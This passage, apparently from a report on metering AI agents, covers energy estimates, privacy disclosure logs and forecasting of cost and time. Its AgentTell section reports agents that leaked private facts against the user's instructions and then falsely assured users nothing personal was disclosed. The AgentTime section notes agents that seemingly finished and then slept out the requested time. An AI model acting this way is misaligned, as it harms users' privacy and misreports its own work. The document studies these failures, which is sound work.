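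The emissions estimate can depend more on the method than on the country. EcoLogits gives 6 kg for the ten weeks on Poland's coal-heavy grid, while the cache-aware model gives 9.7 kg on Sweden's grid, one of the cleanest in Europe.

Better token counts would help much less. Adding the delegated tokens that the engineer's main records missed raised the energy estimate by only 5%. Delegated work was a small part of the total, and most of it ran on a small model.

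### Why a meter should show the range

A meter that displayed "177 g" for the example run would imply a precision that no current method has. A more accurate display would show 28–460 Wh, or 11–177 g on an average US grid, with a note that the low figure excludes cached text. Averaging the two estimates would hide how much they differ, and the midpoint has no more evidence behind it than either end.

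A single figure can also mislead a user who only wants to compare two ways of working. If the engineer had started every task in a new session, the cache-aware estimate would have fallen by 61%, from 248 to 97 kWh. EcoLogits would have shown no change, so a user who relied on it would conclude that clearing old context saves no energy.

Other methods show that the limits of the range are approximate. Llopis-Garcia counts a cached token as a twentieth of an output token. With the figures for a mid-sized model and the world-average grid, this gives roughly 30 g for the example run, excluding training, which is toward the lower end of the range.

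Yan, Li and Liu (2026) get much higher figures in *AgentDecarbonizer*. They started from a published estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long reasoning request to GPT-5 and divided the energy among tokens in proportion to OpenAI's prices. At their rates, the example run would use about 1,300 Wh, nearly three times the top of the range. Part of the difference may be that the model is larger, but the method also assumes that energy use is proportional to price.

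That assumption can fail badly, though it is convenient because prices are public. Wickham estimates 0.20 kWh per dollar of use, based on the price and power draw of an open model. At that rate, the example run would use about 1.5 kWh on Claude Fable 5 and 0.43 kWh on Fable 5.2. The second estimate is lower mainly because Anthropic cut its price for cached tokens, which doesn't make the chips more efficient. Sustainable AI Group found that the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons between two models.

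### Why figures for chat mislead

Published energy figures for chatbots are much smaller. Google reported a median of 0.24 Wh for a text prompt to Gemini, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT query. Microsoft researchers estimated a median of 0.34 Wh for large models in *Energy Use of AI Inference*. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates about 0.3 Wh, assuming that a query occupies one high-end GPU for a second. It treats the energy used to read the input as negligible for a typed question, but not for a very long input.

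These figures may well be accurate for chat. But a meter that applied Google's figure to an agent would show 0.24 Wh for the example run, because the user typed only one prompt. The run used the energy of about 120 such prompts by EcoLogits' estimate, and of 1,900 by the cache-aware estimate.

Part of the error comes from the number of calls. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, recorded eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls, about 12 per prompt. He estimates that each prompt used about 150 Wh, roughly 600 times the median for chat, with a range of 250 to 1,200 times.

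Multiplying a median by the number of prompts would also underestimate total energy, even if every prompt led to a single call. The total depends on the average, which a few very large requests raise far above the median. In Garland and Heneghan's model of university use, the most demanding 10% of requests account for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts understates the total by a factor of 3.4 for present use, and by a factor of about 15 in a 2030 scenario with more agents. Their model caps requests at 128,000 tokens, which is less than the example call's context.

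### What providers disclose

According to Llopis-Garcia, no major provider publishes how much energy its models use per token, as of fall 2026. Google gives a figure for the median prompt in one product but no token count. The French developer Mistral gives a figure for a 400-token response but doesn't state the length of the input. Neither figure can be converted into a rate for an agent. Hausfather notes that Anthropic has published no figure per prompt or per token and doesn't disclose where its data centers are.

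Cloud customers get somewhat more information. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer tools that assign each customer a share of the provider's emissions, and Google lists its Gemini service separately. But none of these tools breaks AI use down by model, so a customer could learn how much a month of AI use emitted but not which model or task was responsible.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption and make it available to regulators, but does not require them to give it to customers. Llopis-Garcia reads this as mainly covering training, though the text is ambiguous. Companies that buy AI services may create more pressure to disclose. From 2027, revised European reporting standards ask the largest firms to state, where applicable, the emissions from the cloud computing and data-center services they buy, and they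 will need figures from their suppliers.

CLEER's makers hope their estimates will provoke better disclosure. In Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), Boris Gamazaychikov, who runs Sustainable AI Group, invites any provider that thinks the numbers are wrong to prove it with data. It would help a meter most if providers disclosed the energy per token for fresh, cached and output tokens at several context lengths, along with the region that handled each call. This data would replace most of the guesswork in the formula without revealing the model's design.

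### What lowers the footprint

Starting unrelated tasks in new sessions is the simplest measure because it needs no new software. The 61% saving is an upper limit, since it excludes any extra calls needed to recover lost information. It also depends on how accurately the cache-aware model accounts for re-reading.

Choosing a smaller model is the other step users control directly. For the tokens in the ten-week record, the cache-aware model estimates that Anthropic's Opus uses about ten times as much energy as the company's small model, Haiku. CLEER finds a smaller gap, nearly fourfold on average, between the high-capability and lightweight models of several providers. These comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed. As with money, failed attempts add to the total, so energy per completed task is the better measure.

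Using fewer agents can also save energy. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) compared designs that used one, two or several agents with a single query to a model. They measured accuracy, time and energy for six open models on five software tasks, such as writing code and finding security flaws. The designs with several agents used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query on average, and took about six times as long.

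The extra agents rarely improved the results. The single query had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks, and several agents did best on the fifth, finding security flaws. Astekin and colleagues also found 66 setups that no other setup beat on accuracy, energy and time together, and only one of them used several agents. But a model could attempt all of these tasks in a single query, which isn't possible when an agent has to explore a large codebase and run its tests. The result is therefore better evidence against adding agents by default than against using an agent at all.

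Scheduling runs the same work on cleaner electricity. Yan and colleagues built AgentDecarbonizer, which takes a task and a deadline from the user. A small model on the user's computer estimates how long the task will take and is designed to err on the long side. The software forecasts the carbon intensity of several grids in 15-minute steps and picks the cleanest periods before the deadline. It updates the plan as the agent works and lets the agent run normally if time runs short.

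Moving a run to another region uses extra energy, because the cache usually stays behind and the new data center has to process the whole context again. AgentDecarbonizer moves the work only if the expected carbon saving is larger than the emissions from this reprocessing. At Yan and colleagues' rates, rebuilding the example run's context would take about 246 Wh. Halfway through the run, when about 660 Wh of work remains, a move would reduce emissions only if the new grid's carbon intensity were below 73% of the old one's. At 2025 average intensities, moving from Great Britain (174 g per kWh) to Finland (68 g) would reduce emissions, but moving to Austria (164 g) would not.

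The threshold depends on the energy model. In the cache-aware model, rebuilding the context uses only about 19 Wh, or 4% of the run's energy, so moves would be worthwhile more often.

Yan and colleagues tested the system with four electricity grids and 60 agent tasks, which they combined into six long workloads. With a 24-hour deadline, the system cut estimated emissions by 57.9% compared with the average of the four grids. Much of that reduction came from choosing a cleaner grid. Compared with picking the cleanest grid at the start, the system cut estimated emissions by 37.5% with a 24-hour deadline and 3.3% with a three-hour deadline. Most of the reduction beyond a good initial choice therefore depends on the user being able to wait.

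These savings are not yet available to most users. Yan and colleagues simulated the moves between grids because the model they used, GPT-5.4, doesn't let users choose a location for each request. They also assume that the cache survives while a run pauses in the same region. Anthropic's default five-minute cache would expire during a 15-minute pause, so the run would have to rebuild the context even if it stayed in the same region.

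### One user's total and everyone's

Masley argues in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* that chatbots don't meaningfully raise anyone's carbon footprint, and that the climate movement should focus its limited attention on power plants, driving and meat. At 0.3 Wh per query, the claim about footprints holds up. But Masley's argument is about chatbots, and heavy users of agents use more energy in total.

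| User | Basis of the estimate | kWh per million tokens | kWh per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | EcoLogits | 0.01 | 43 |
| Engineer | Cache-aware model | 0.25 | 1,070 |
| Hausfather | Published rates per token | 0.05 | 1,100 |
| Wickham | Price | 0.20 | 2,200 |

The engineer's use equals 0.4% of an average US household's electricity use by one method and 10% by the other. Hausfather puts his own emissions at about 370 kg a year, slightly more than an electric clothes dryer's and about 2% of an average American's footprint. Wickham estimates 780 kg, compared with 25,400 kg from a year of frequent flying. For people like these, agents are a noticeable new source of emissions but far from the largest.

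One person's energy use can be much higher if their agents do more. At Wickham's 0.20 kWh per dollar, the $2,400 of AI that OpenAI's median researcher used each day would take 480 kWh, about what 17 average US homes use in a day. The conversion from price is rough, but even a fifth of that would match the daily use of about three homes.

The concern is that AI's energy use is growing. Llopis-Garcia cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers focused on AI will use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. Hausfather writes that the computing an AI chip can do per unit of energy has risen about 150-fold since 2016, but total energy consumption has kept growing because people use more computing.

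The two views concern different decisions. A personal total helps someone decide whether to change their own habits, and for most users other changes would matter more. It is little help in deciding whether providers should build data centers that run on gas. Hausfather, who holds both views, thinks that restraint by a small number of heavy users would barely affect the total, whereas running the same work on mostly clean power would cut his footprint by about 90%. He adds that natural gas makes up nearly three-quarters of the on-site generation planned for US data centers. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes such a gas supply by default, at 640 g per kWh. Without any change in what the user did, the example run would emit 18–294 g on that supply instead of 11–177 g.

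## Recording what private data an agent discloses

Privacy has no natural unit, unlike money, energy and time, because the harm in passing on a fact depends on who receives it and why. A patient loses nothing by telling a clinic about a knee injury, but might lose a promotion if a manager found out. A meter can count the facts an agent sends, but one fact sent to the wrong recipient may do more harm than ten sent to the right ones.

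In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, each social setting has its own norms about who may share what with whom, and a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks those norms. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a disclosure by five attributes: the type of data, the sender, the subject (the person the data is about), the recipient, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the data is shared, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality). A change in any one of them can make an acceptable disclosure harmful.

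Whether people accept a disclosure also depends on how detailed it is. Guo and colleagues showed 169 people situations in which sharing some information would break a privacy norm, with nine versions of each message. On average, people accepted 74% of the vague, anonymous versions but 29% of the detailed ones that identified the person.

### A score or a log

A tool can show privacy risk as a single score, such as "medium" or 6 out of 10, which users can read quickly and compare between runs. But the software has to rate how harmful each disclosure is, and current models aren't good at this. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgments from 599 people, concludes that a single AI judge can't yet reliably assess whether a disclosure is acceptable. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the best model was given six examples of a person's past decisions and predicted only 72% of the new ones correctly,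 compared with about half for always guessing "yes".

A score also doesn't show which disclosures produced it. A 6 could mean a dozen trivial disclosures or one serious one, and the user can't tell which recipient to worry about.

A disclosure log lists each disclosure separately, with the data, the recipient, the purpose and whether the user can reverse it. Reversibility is the hardest of these to record because it depends on what the recipient keeps. Researchers have to test this from outside even for the best-known assistants, as *FORGETMENOT* (2026) does for five products, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Users seem to want help managing data after it has been shared. When 116 Americans compared nine ideas for privacy agents in *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), the three they ranked highest all offered this.

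A log can hide a risk that arises only from combined data, such as a postcode, a birth date and an employer that together identify someone. It also helps only if people read it. In a user study of the Android tool *PrivacyAssist* (2026), 44% of participants were concerned about the collection of sensitive data, but only 19% regularly checked app permissions and 10% consistently read the data-safety labels.

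### The log for a medical appointment

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book the knee specialist my doctor recommended for next week, and put it in my calendar." The agent finds the referral in the user's email, checks the calendar, fills in the clinic's booking form and creates a calendar entry. The log might look like this:

| Data | Recipient | Purpose | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
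| Referral email with name, date of birth, insurance number and diagnosis | Model provider | Find the clinic and the details it needs | Depends on what the provider keeps |
| Next week's calendar, including a job interview | Model provider | Find a free time | Depends on what the provider keeps |
| Name, date of birth, insurance number and diagnosis | Clinic | Book the appointment | Unlikely, because clinics keep patient records |
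| Phone number | Clinic | Confirm the appointment | The user can ask the clinic to delete it |
| Phone number | Reminder service on the clinic's page | Not needed | The user can ask, but can't check |
| Employer, revealed by choosing "Book through my employer's plan" | Clinic | Not needed, if a general option works | No |
| Calendar entry titled "Knee surgery consultation" | Colleagues who share the calendar | Reserve the time | The user can change the title, but colleagues may have read it |

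The agent discloses the diagnosis to the model provider, the clinic and the user's colleagues. The clinic needs it but the colleagues don't, so a score based only on the type of data would miss the main problem. The agent doesn't tell the clinic about the job interview, but that information still leaves the user's computer if the model runs on a provider's servers.

The second use of the phone number is a known trap. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tests whether agents fill in optional personal fields or enter data into unnecessary parts of a form, such as a "Priority Scheduling" section that has another phone number field. The calendar entry is easy to overlook because creating it feels like making a private note. A prompt in *Capable but Careless* (2026) therefore includes an instruction to work out who will read the agent's output and a reminder that every invitee can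 see an event's description.

The total number of disclosures depends on how the software divides the data. The referral email could count as one disclosure or four, and the calendar as one or twenty, so the individual rows are more useful than the total.

### Why the agent can't write its own log

In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show why the simplest way to produce a log, asking the agent what it disclosed, doesn't work. They gave browser agents two tasks in a row. In the first, the agent learned a private fact about the user, such as their occupation. In the second, it visited another website, where it could choose an option matching that fact or a general option that worked just as well. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

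The agents, which ran on six models, still chose the matching option in 61% of 7,630 sessions. Agents that held a different fact chose that option only about 1% of the time, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. In 35% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. One agent said it had used the user's subscription plan only "internally" to pick the right guide, but the website's access log recorded which guide it opened.

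The agents were much more careful with some facts than others. They rarely revealed which health provider held the user's records, and usually entered the details by hand instead. The websites were simple and artificial, so the rates may differ on real ones. But the false assurances alone justify building the log from a record of the agent's actions rather than from its own account.

That record has to include clicks as well as text. *SPILLage* (2026) distinguishes oversharing through typed content from oversharing through behavior, such as clicks and filters, and points out that scanning text catches only the first. In the appointment example, scanning the booking form for the employer's name would find nothing.

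### PrivWeb: hiding data before the agent reads it

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that controls what a browser agent can read. When the agent requests a web page, PrivWeb extracts the text, and a small language model on the user's own computer looks for 13 types of private information. PrivWeb removes any private information found and passes the rest of the page to the agent. It also highlights each item on the user's screen for about three seconds.

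PrivWeb asks the user to choose "Allow" or "Deny" for financial information, ID numbers, online identities and email addresses, and pauses the agent until they do. It hides other types of data, such as names and health information, without pausing, and lists them in a side panel where the user can release them. In the appointment example, the agent would stop for the user's email address but not for the diagnosis. This approach reduces interruptions, but it treats data according to its type, regardless of who receives it.

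Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested PrivWeb's detection on 100 web tasks containing 2,189 private items. The local model's average accuracy was 75.4%. It reached 100% for health and financial information, but only about 72% for ID numbers and 71% for online identities, two of the types that are supposed to pause the agent. PrivWeb also can't detect text in some page elements, such as embedded PDFs. Scanning a page took 6.4 seconds on average. The recorded tasks averaged 19 steps, so scanning at every step would add about two minutes to each.

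In a user study, 14 people completed tasks with the full version of PrivWeb, a version that showed notices but offered no control, and a version that had neither. They rated the full version best at protecting personal information, and 13 preferred it. They found notices without control more frustrating than the full version, and one participant said of these notices, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all."

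The study measured what participants thought of the protection, not how much data the agents received, and participants seldom corrected items that PrivWeb had missed. The study is therefore better evidence that people like having an "Allow" button than that they use it well. Participants' ratings of control and willingness to use the software didn't differ significantly between versions. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23.

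### GAAP: enforcing permissions outside the model

PrivWeb doesn't control where an agent sends data once the user has let the agent read it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system that does. GAAP stores the user's private data in a database under names such as "date of birth". The model sees only these names unless the user allows it to see the values.

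The model writes a plan, a short program that lists the tools to call, and GAAP runs the plan. When a step needs the date of birth, GAAP fetches the value and labels it. The label follows the data through every later step that uses it. Before a step sends anything to an outside service, GAAP checks the labels against the user's saved permissions, each of which allows or forbids sending one item to one recipient.

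If GAAP finds a matching permission, it allows or blocks the step without asking. Otherwise it pauses the run and asks the user, then saves the answer unless the user allows the disclosure "just once". A user who allows the clinic to have their phone number won't have to approve it again at the next appointment. GAAP would still ask before sending the number to the separate reminder service.

GAAP also labels steps that depend on private data. If the plan chooses a booking option by checking who the user's employer is, the resulting step carries the "employer" label even if the employer's name appears nowhere in the message. In principle, this would catch the kind of leak in AgentTell. But GAAP is built for services with well-defined interfaces, and someone has to write a description of who receives the data from each tool, whereas AgentTell's agents clicked through ordinary web pages.

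GAAP logs the data item, recipient, time and exact values of each disclosure. It also uses the log to track data that comes back. For example, if a clinic that received the user's date of birth returns a confirmation, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it may contain anything the clinic received earlier, unless the tool's description rules that out. If the user then asks the agent to forward the confirmation to a friend, GAAP can prompt the user about the date of birth that may be inside it. The log has no fields for the purpose of a disclosure or whether it can be reversed.

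Stanley and colleagues compared GAAP with an unprotected agent and several other systems. In one of them, Conseca, an isolated model writes a policy for each task, and that policy then allows or denies the agent's actions. Another is a version of GAAP that writes its plans in Python instead of GAAP's own simpler language.

| System | Attacks that ever succeeded, of 7 | Questions per task | Input and output tokens, 157 tasks | Cost, 157 tasks | Time per task |
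|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 7 | 0 | 4.6 and 0.2 million | $28 | 28 s |
| Conseca | 5 | 0.2 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GAAP | 0 | 1.5 | 5.9 and 1.7 million | $81 | 188 s |
| GAAP with Python plans | Not tested | Not reported | 3.8 and 3.6 million | $127 | 382 s |

GAAP blocked every attempt to steal data because its check doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it completed slightly fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks, it did about as well as the unprotected agent. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks with more unexpected turns, it did 10% worse. On Stanley and colleagues' own 20 tasks, it failed two more than either the unprotected agent or Conseca. An earlier system, CaMeL, did worse than GAAP on AgentDojo and completed none of AgentDyn's tasks in the benchmark's own tests.

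Some of GAAP's failures came from planning ahead. In one task, the plan ruled out attempting a purchase twice, but the shop asked for a one-time code and a second attempt. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure. If a user refused some, the agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

Saved answers reduced the number of questions per task from 3.8 to 1.5, and from 57 to 7 for the most demanding task. But 80 of the 100 tasks in this test were variations on the other 20, so the same data and recipients recurred. Someone whose errands vary more would have to answer more questions.

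GAAP's protection nearly triples the cost of a task, from about 18 to 51 cents, mainly because its plans include steps for situations that never arise. A task also takes over three minutes instead of half a minute. That delay may be acceptable when the agent books an appointment in the background, but not when it answers a quick question.

GAAP's permissions record the data and the recipient but not the purpose, so permission to give the clinic a phone number for a booking would also cover a later request from the clinic's marketing department. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop the agent from booking the wrong day.

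### The meter reads private data too

Software has to read an email to recognize a diagnosis in it. If it sends the text to a remote model for checking, the privacy meter itself discloses private data. PrivWeb avoids this by using a local model, which is less accurate. The local model scored 75.4%, while GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers, scored 82.1% on the same test. An even smaller local model took 4 seconds per page instead of 6.4, but its accuracy fell to 58.9%.

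GAAP checks permissions without a model, but its database holds the user's most sensitive details in one place, and its log keeps a copy of everything the agent has sent. Anyone who accessed these files would learn more than any single recipient did. A log could store only the names of items, such as "insurance number", but then the user couldn't check whether the agent had sent the right number. Keeping the values on the user's computer and deleting them after a set period would be a reasonable compromise.

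GAAP also relies on users to keep private data out of their instructions, because it treats instructions as public. A user who types "I'm 52 and my knee hurts, find me a surgeon" has already disclosed their age and knee pain to the provider.

### Whether people catch leaks in an agent's drafts

Both systems rely on the user to make good decisions when asked. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, November 2024) was the first study of how well people oversee the privacy of an agent's messages. It assigned 300 Americans to six situations, such as answering a mother's question about work or posting about a trip on Facebook. Participants wrote their own message and then read an agent's version, which contained sensitive details that most people would consider inappropriate to share. Before anyone had mentioned privacy to them, they chose the version they preferred or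 said that both were good.

The researchers pointed out the sensitive details only afterwards and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one, so that they could judge each participant by that person's own standards. On average, participants' own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. The messages they chose disclosed 55.0%, or 38.4% if "both are good" doesn't count as accepting the agent's version. 48% of participants preferred the agent's message or found it equally good.

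The researchers sorted all but four participants into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Preferred message | Rated any detail as harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the leak and rejected the message | 85 | Own | Yes |
| Wanted to sound like themselves | 38 | Own | Yes |
| Wanted to sound like themselves | 22 | Own | No |
| Valued the agent's usefulness | 64 | Agent's or both | Yes |
| Valued the agent's usefulness | 58 | Agent's or both | No |
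| Disclosed the harmful details in their own draft too | 29 | Mixed | Yes |

Only the 85 people in the first row protected the information for privacy reasons. The 38 in the row below also avoided the leak, but they did so because they preferred their own voice, so they might have accepted the message if the agent had imitated their style better. The 80 people who saw no harm in any detail had no leak to notice by their own standards. Of the other 216 people in the table, 39% noticed the leak and rejected the message.

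These figures don't show how often agents leak, because the researchers chose messages that leaked private details. Those details were also fictional, and people might guard their own secrets more closely. But writing a draft first probably made participants more attentive than someone who just receives an agent's message and clicks "Send". The messages came from 2023 and 2024 models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may leak less, but they also write better, and good writing was one reason people overlooked the leaks.

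*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used participants' real information. In the experiment, 450 people watched an agent speak for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Among those whose agent had access to everything, including details they had marked as sensitive, 62.7% recognized that it had revealed some of those details. This is a higher share than in the 2024 study, but participants in the later study were asked directly whether the agent had disclosed anything sensitive, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

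### Asking often or deciding silently

The group-chat experiment also compared three ways of involving the user. Participants correctly identified leaks 68% of the time when the agent asked for approval only if a detector found sensitive information, 62% when they had to approve every message, and 58% when the agent never asked. With about 150 people in each group, the six-point gap between the first two could easily be due to chance. Approving every message did not appear to work better than approving only the flagged ones, and people felt more in control when the agent asked selectively.

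If users are asked only when a detector flags a message, they depend on the detector. In this experiment, which covered 2,250 messages, it missed 61 of those that contained a leak, about 16%, and raised only three false alarms. Software that decides without asking carries the same risk and gives the user no chance to step in. Conseca prompted the user once for every seven or eight prompts from GAAP, but it let some attacks through.

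Asking users for permission more often doesn't guarantee better decisions, partly because repeated prompts tire them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a scripted assistant that tried to read their bank transactions and private messages, neither of which its task required. When the assistant asked about every action, 35% of participants approved each of these requests. When a model handled routine actions and the assistant asked only about the rest, 41% let it read the transactions and 43% the messages.

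A third group set rules in advance. Ten of its 35 members banned access to private information, two allowed it and 23 chose "ask me", which postponed the decision until the assistant requested access. Most of those 23 then said yes, so the assistant read the transactions of 49% of the whole group and the messages of 54%. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control. The groups were small, and Yan added people to the third group later without random assignment, so the differences between the groups are uncertain. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help.

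A sensibly designed agent for booking appointments would leave optional fields blank without asking, since the user loses nothing by it. It would ask before sending a piece of data to a new recipient, and reuse the answer only for the same purpose. It would log the decisions it made without asking as well as those the user approved, so that the user could find and change a bad rule. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asked for something close to this, with a record of what the agent has done and clearer ways to limit what it can do.

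## Forecasting cost and time before a run

A log of tokens, energy or disclosures covers only what an agent has already done. Before starting a run, a user needs a forecast of whether it will cost 50 cents or $10 and take five minutes or an hour. Software can prompt the agent for an estimate or calculate one from similar past runs, and it can revise either estimate as the run proceeds. Agents are poor at estimating both their token use and their time. Past runs give more reliable ranges, but these are wide until the run is under way.

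### Asking the agent

Asking the agent for an estimate is convenient because it can look at the files before it answers, and nobody has to build a separate forecaster. Bai and colleagues tested this with the same eight models and 500 software problems as in their cost study. Each agent could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. They prompted it to split the job into stages and estimate the input tokens, output tokens and total cost.

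The estimates were only weakly correlated with actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in actual use. All eight models also tended to underestimate, most severely for input tokens. Their input predictions stayed low even when the agents read millions of tokens.

The forecast also costs money, because the agent has to inspect the code to make it. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%, and those of two older Claude models cost more than 200%. For the $2.17 example run, that would be less than 13 cents, 69 cents and more than $4.34. The two most expensive forecasters weren't the most accurate. Bai and colleagues suggest using the forecasts only to flag tasks likely to be expensive, so that the user can approve them first.

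Models also forecast poorly when asked for a range instead of a single number. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings, including software repair and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model and asked, after every step, how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. On successful software runs, the ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model.

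The models also warned of failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A user who relied on the agent to recognize a failing run would usually have used most of the budget before getting a warning.

### Calculating from past runs

A person's sense of how hard a task is doesn't help much either. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' ratings of how long each problem would take a developer. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

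Records of actual runs are a better starting point. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, trained small statistical models on some of the tasks and tested them on others. Their method describes any stretch of calls with three numbers: the number of calls *n*, the growth in context *g*, and the extra tokens *b* beyond what the calls would have used if the context had kept its starting length. When one stretch follows another, the extra tokens for both together are:

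*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *n*₂*g*₁

The last term counts the tokens from the first stretch that the agent re-reads during the second. If an agent adds 20,000 tokens to its context and then makes 15 more calls, those calls read an additional 300,000 tokens. A forecast that omits this term will be too low for any long run.

Before a run starts, even this method has little information to use. Its average error at that point was 2.2% higher than that of the best competing method in each test. A simpler version had 82% of the error of always guessing the median past run. Someone with only a spreadsheet of old runs can therefore get most of the available accuracy by taking the median.

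The method's ranges were a bigger improvement. Ouyang and colleagues designed them to contain 90% of outcomes. At the start of a run they contained 82.0%, compared with 52.7% for the agents' ranges, partly because they were wider. They spanned about 750,000 tokens on average, more than twice the span of the agents' ranges. Such a wide range is inconvenient for a user who wants a firm price, but the agents' narrower ranges missed the outcome nearly half the time.

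Past runs also have to resemble the new one. On a kind of task missing from the training data, the method's forecasts of the rest of a run had 47% larger errors than the agents' own forecasts. After the researchers added 20 tasks of that kind, its errors were 15% smaller.

These forecasts give only a total number of tokens. To forecast cost, software should record how many tokens of each class past runs used and apply current prices to those counts.

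### Updating during the run

Forecasts improve once the agent starts working. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, TokenCast's average error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 across the updates made after each call. In tests on repeated tasks, the predicted ranges became half as wide and contained 91.2% of outcomes. Some of this improvement comes from having less of the run left to predict. Competing methods had the same advantage, but TokenCast's error at this stage was on average 27.8% lower than the best competing method's.

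The updates took only about 33 milliseconds of computing per run and required no extra calls to a language model, so software could refresh a forecast after every call. Asking the agent again each time would use more tokens, and Lin and colleagues found that later answers weren't reliably better than the first.

### Forecasting running time

Agents' forecasts of running time usually err in the opposite direction and are too high. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, April 2026) asked four models how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing a haiku or a small program. The paper reports estimates four to seven times too long, but this applies only to the two OpenAI models. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, while the two small open models usually guessed too low. Most of the tasks took seconds, so even a guess of one minute could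 be several times too high.

Garikaparthi also tried six jobs that required tools, such as building a web page. GPT-5 finished each in about a minute, which was less time than it had predicted. Four of GPT-4o's jobs ran for about ten minutes, and it had underestimated three of them. Those four runs failed, and their durations differed by no more than seven seconds, which suggests that a time limit stopped them. They are therefore poor evidence of how long the work would have taken.

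*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides newer evidence on longer work, using 222 tasks from 18 existing test collections, including coding, computer use and research. In October 2026 the paper reported forecasts by three recent agents and compared them with separate runs that had no time limit.

| Model | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error | Average bias |
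|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | 3 times too high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 1.4 times too high |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 1.3 times too high |

The errors in the last two columns need different remedies. Dividing GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts by three would remove most of their bias. Rescaling would do little for Fable 5.1, whose forecasts are nearly right on average but scatter widely in both directions. For a ten-minute run, a typical miss by Fable 5.1 would be a forecast of 26 minutes or just under four.

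A user with a deadline might instead tell the agent how long to work. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of such runs within 5% of the requested time, while Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Ending on time doesn't mean the agent worked the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept.

### Why token forecasts are low and time forecasts high

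The two errors look contradictory, since extra calls add both tokens and time.

Re-reading may partly explain why the token forecasts were low. An agent that counts each file it expects to open only once will miss the later calls that include the file again. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that the models did worst on input tokens. But the models also underestimated their output, and Lin and colleagues found underestimates even though they counted only fresh tokens. The agents probably also don't allow for failed tests, wrong turns and retries.

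Models may overestimate how long they will take because they base their forecasts on how long tasks take people. Their training text contains a lot about human task times, but their prompts don't normally include how fast the provider's chips generate text. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times, because the model took longer and came closer to its human-scale guesses. Models do allow somewhat for their own speed, but the allowance may be too small. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long.

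In AgentTime, forecasts rose almost in proportion to actual running times. Guessing a middling time for every task, which would be too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, therefore can't explain much of the bias in recent models. One of Garikaparthi's small open models did guess roughly this way.

An agent could underestimate its calls and still overestimate its time. For example, an agent that expects 20 calls of 30 seconds each but makes 40 calls of 10 seconds would forecast ten minutes for a run that takes less than seven. It would also use far more tokens than it predicted. This explanation fits the results but is untested, because none of these studies asked the same agents to forecast both tokens and time for the same tasks.

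### The user's own time

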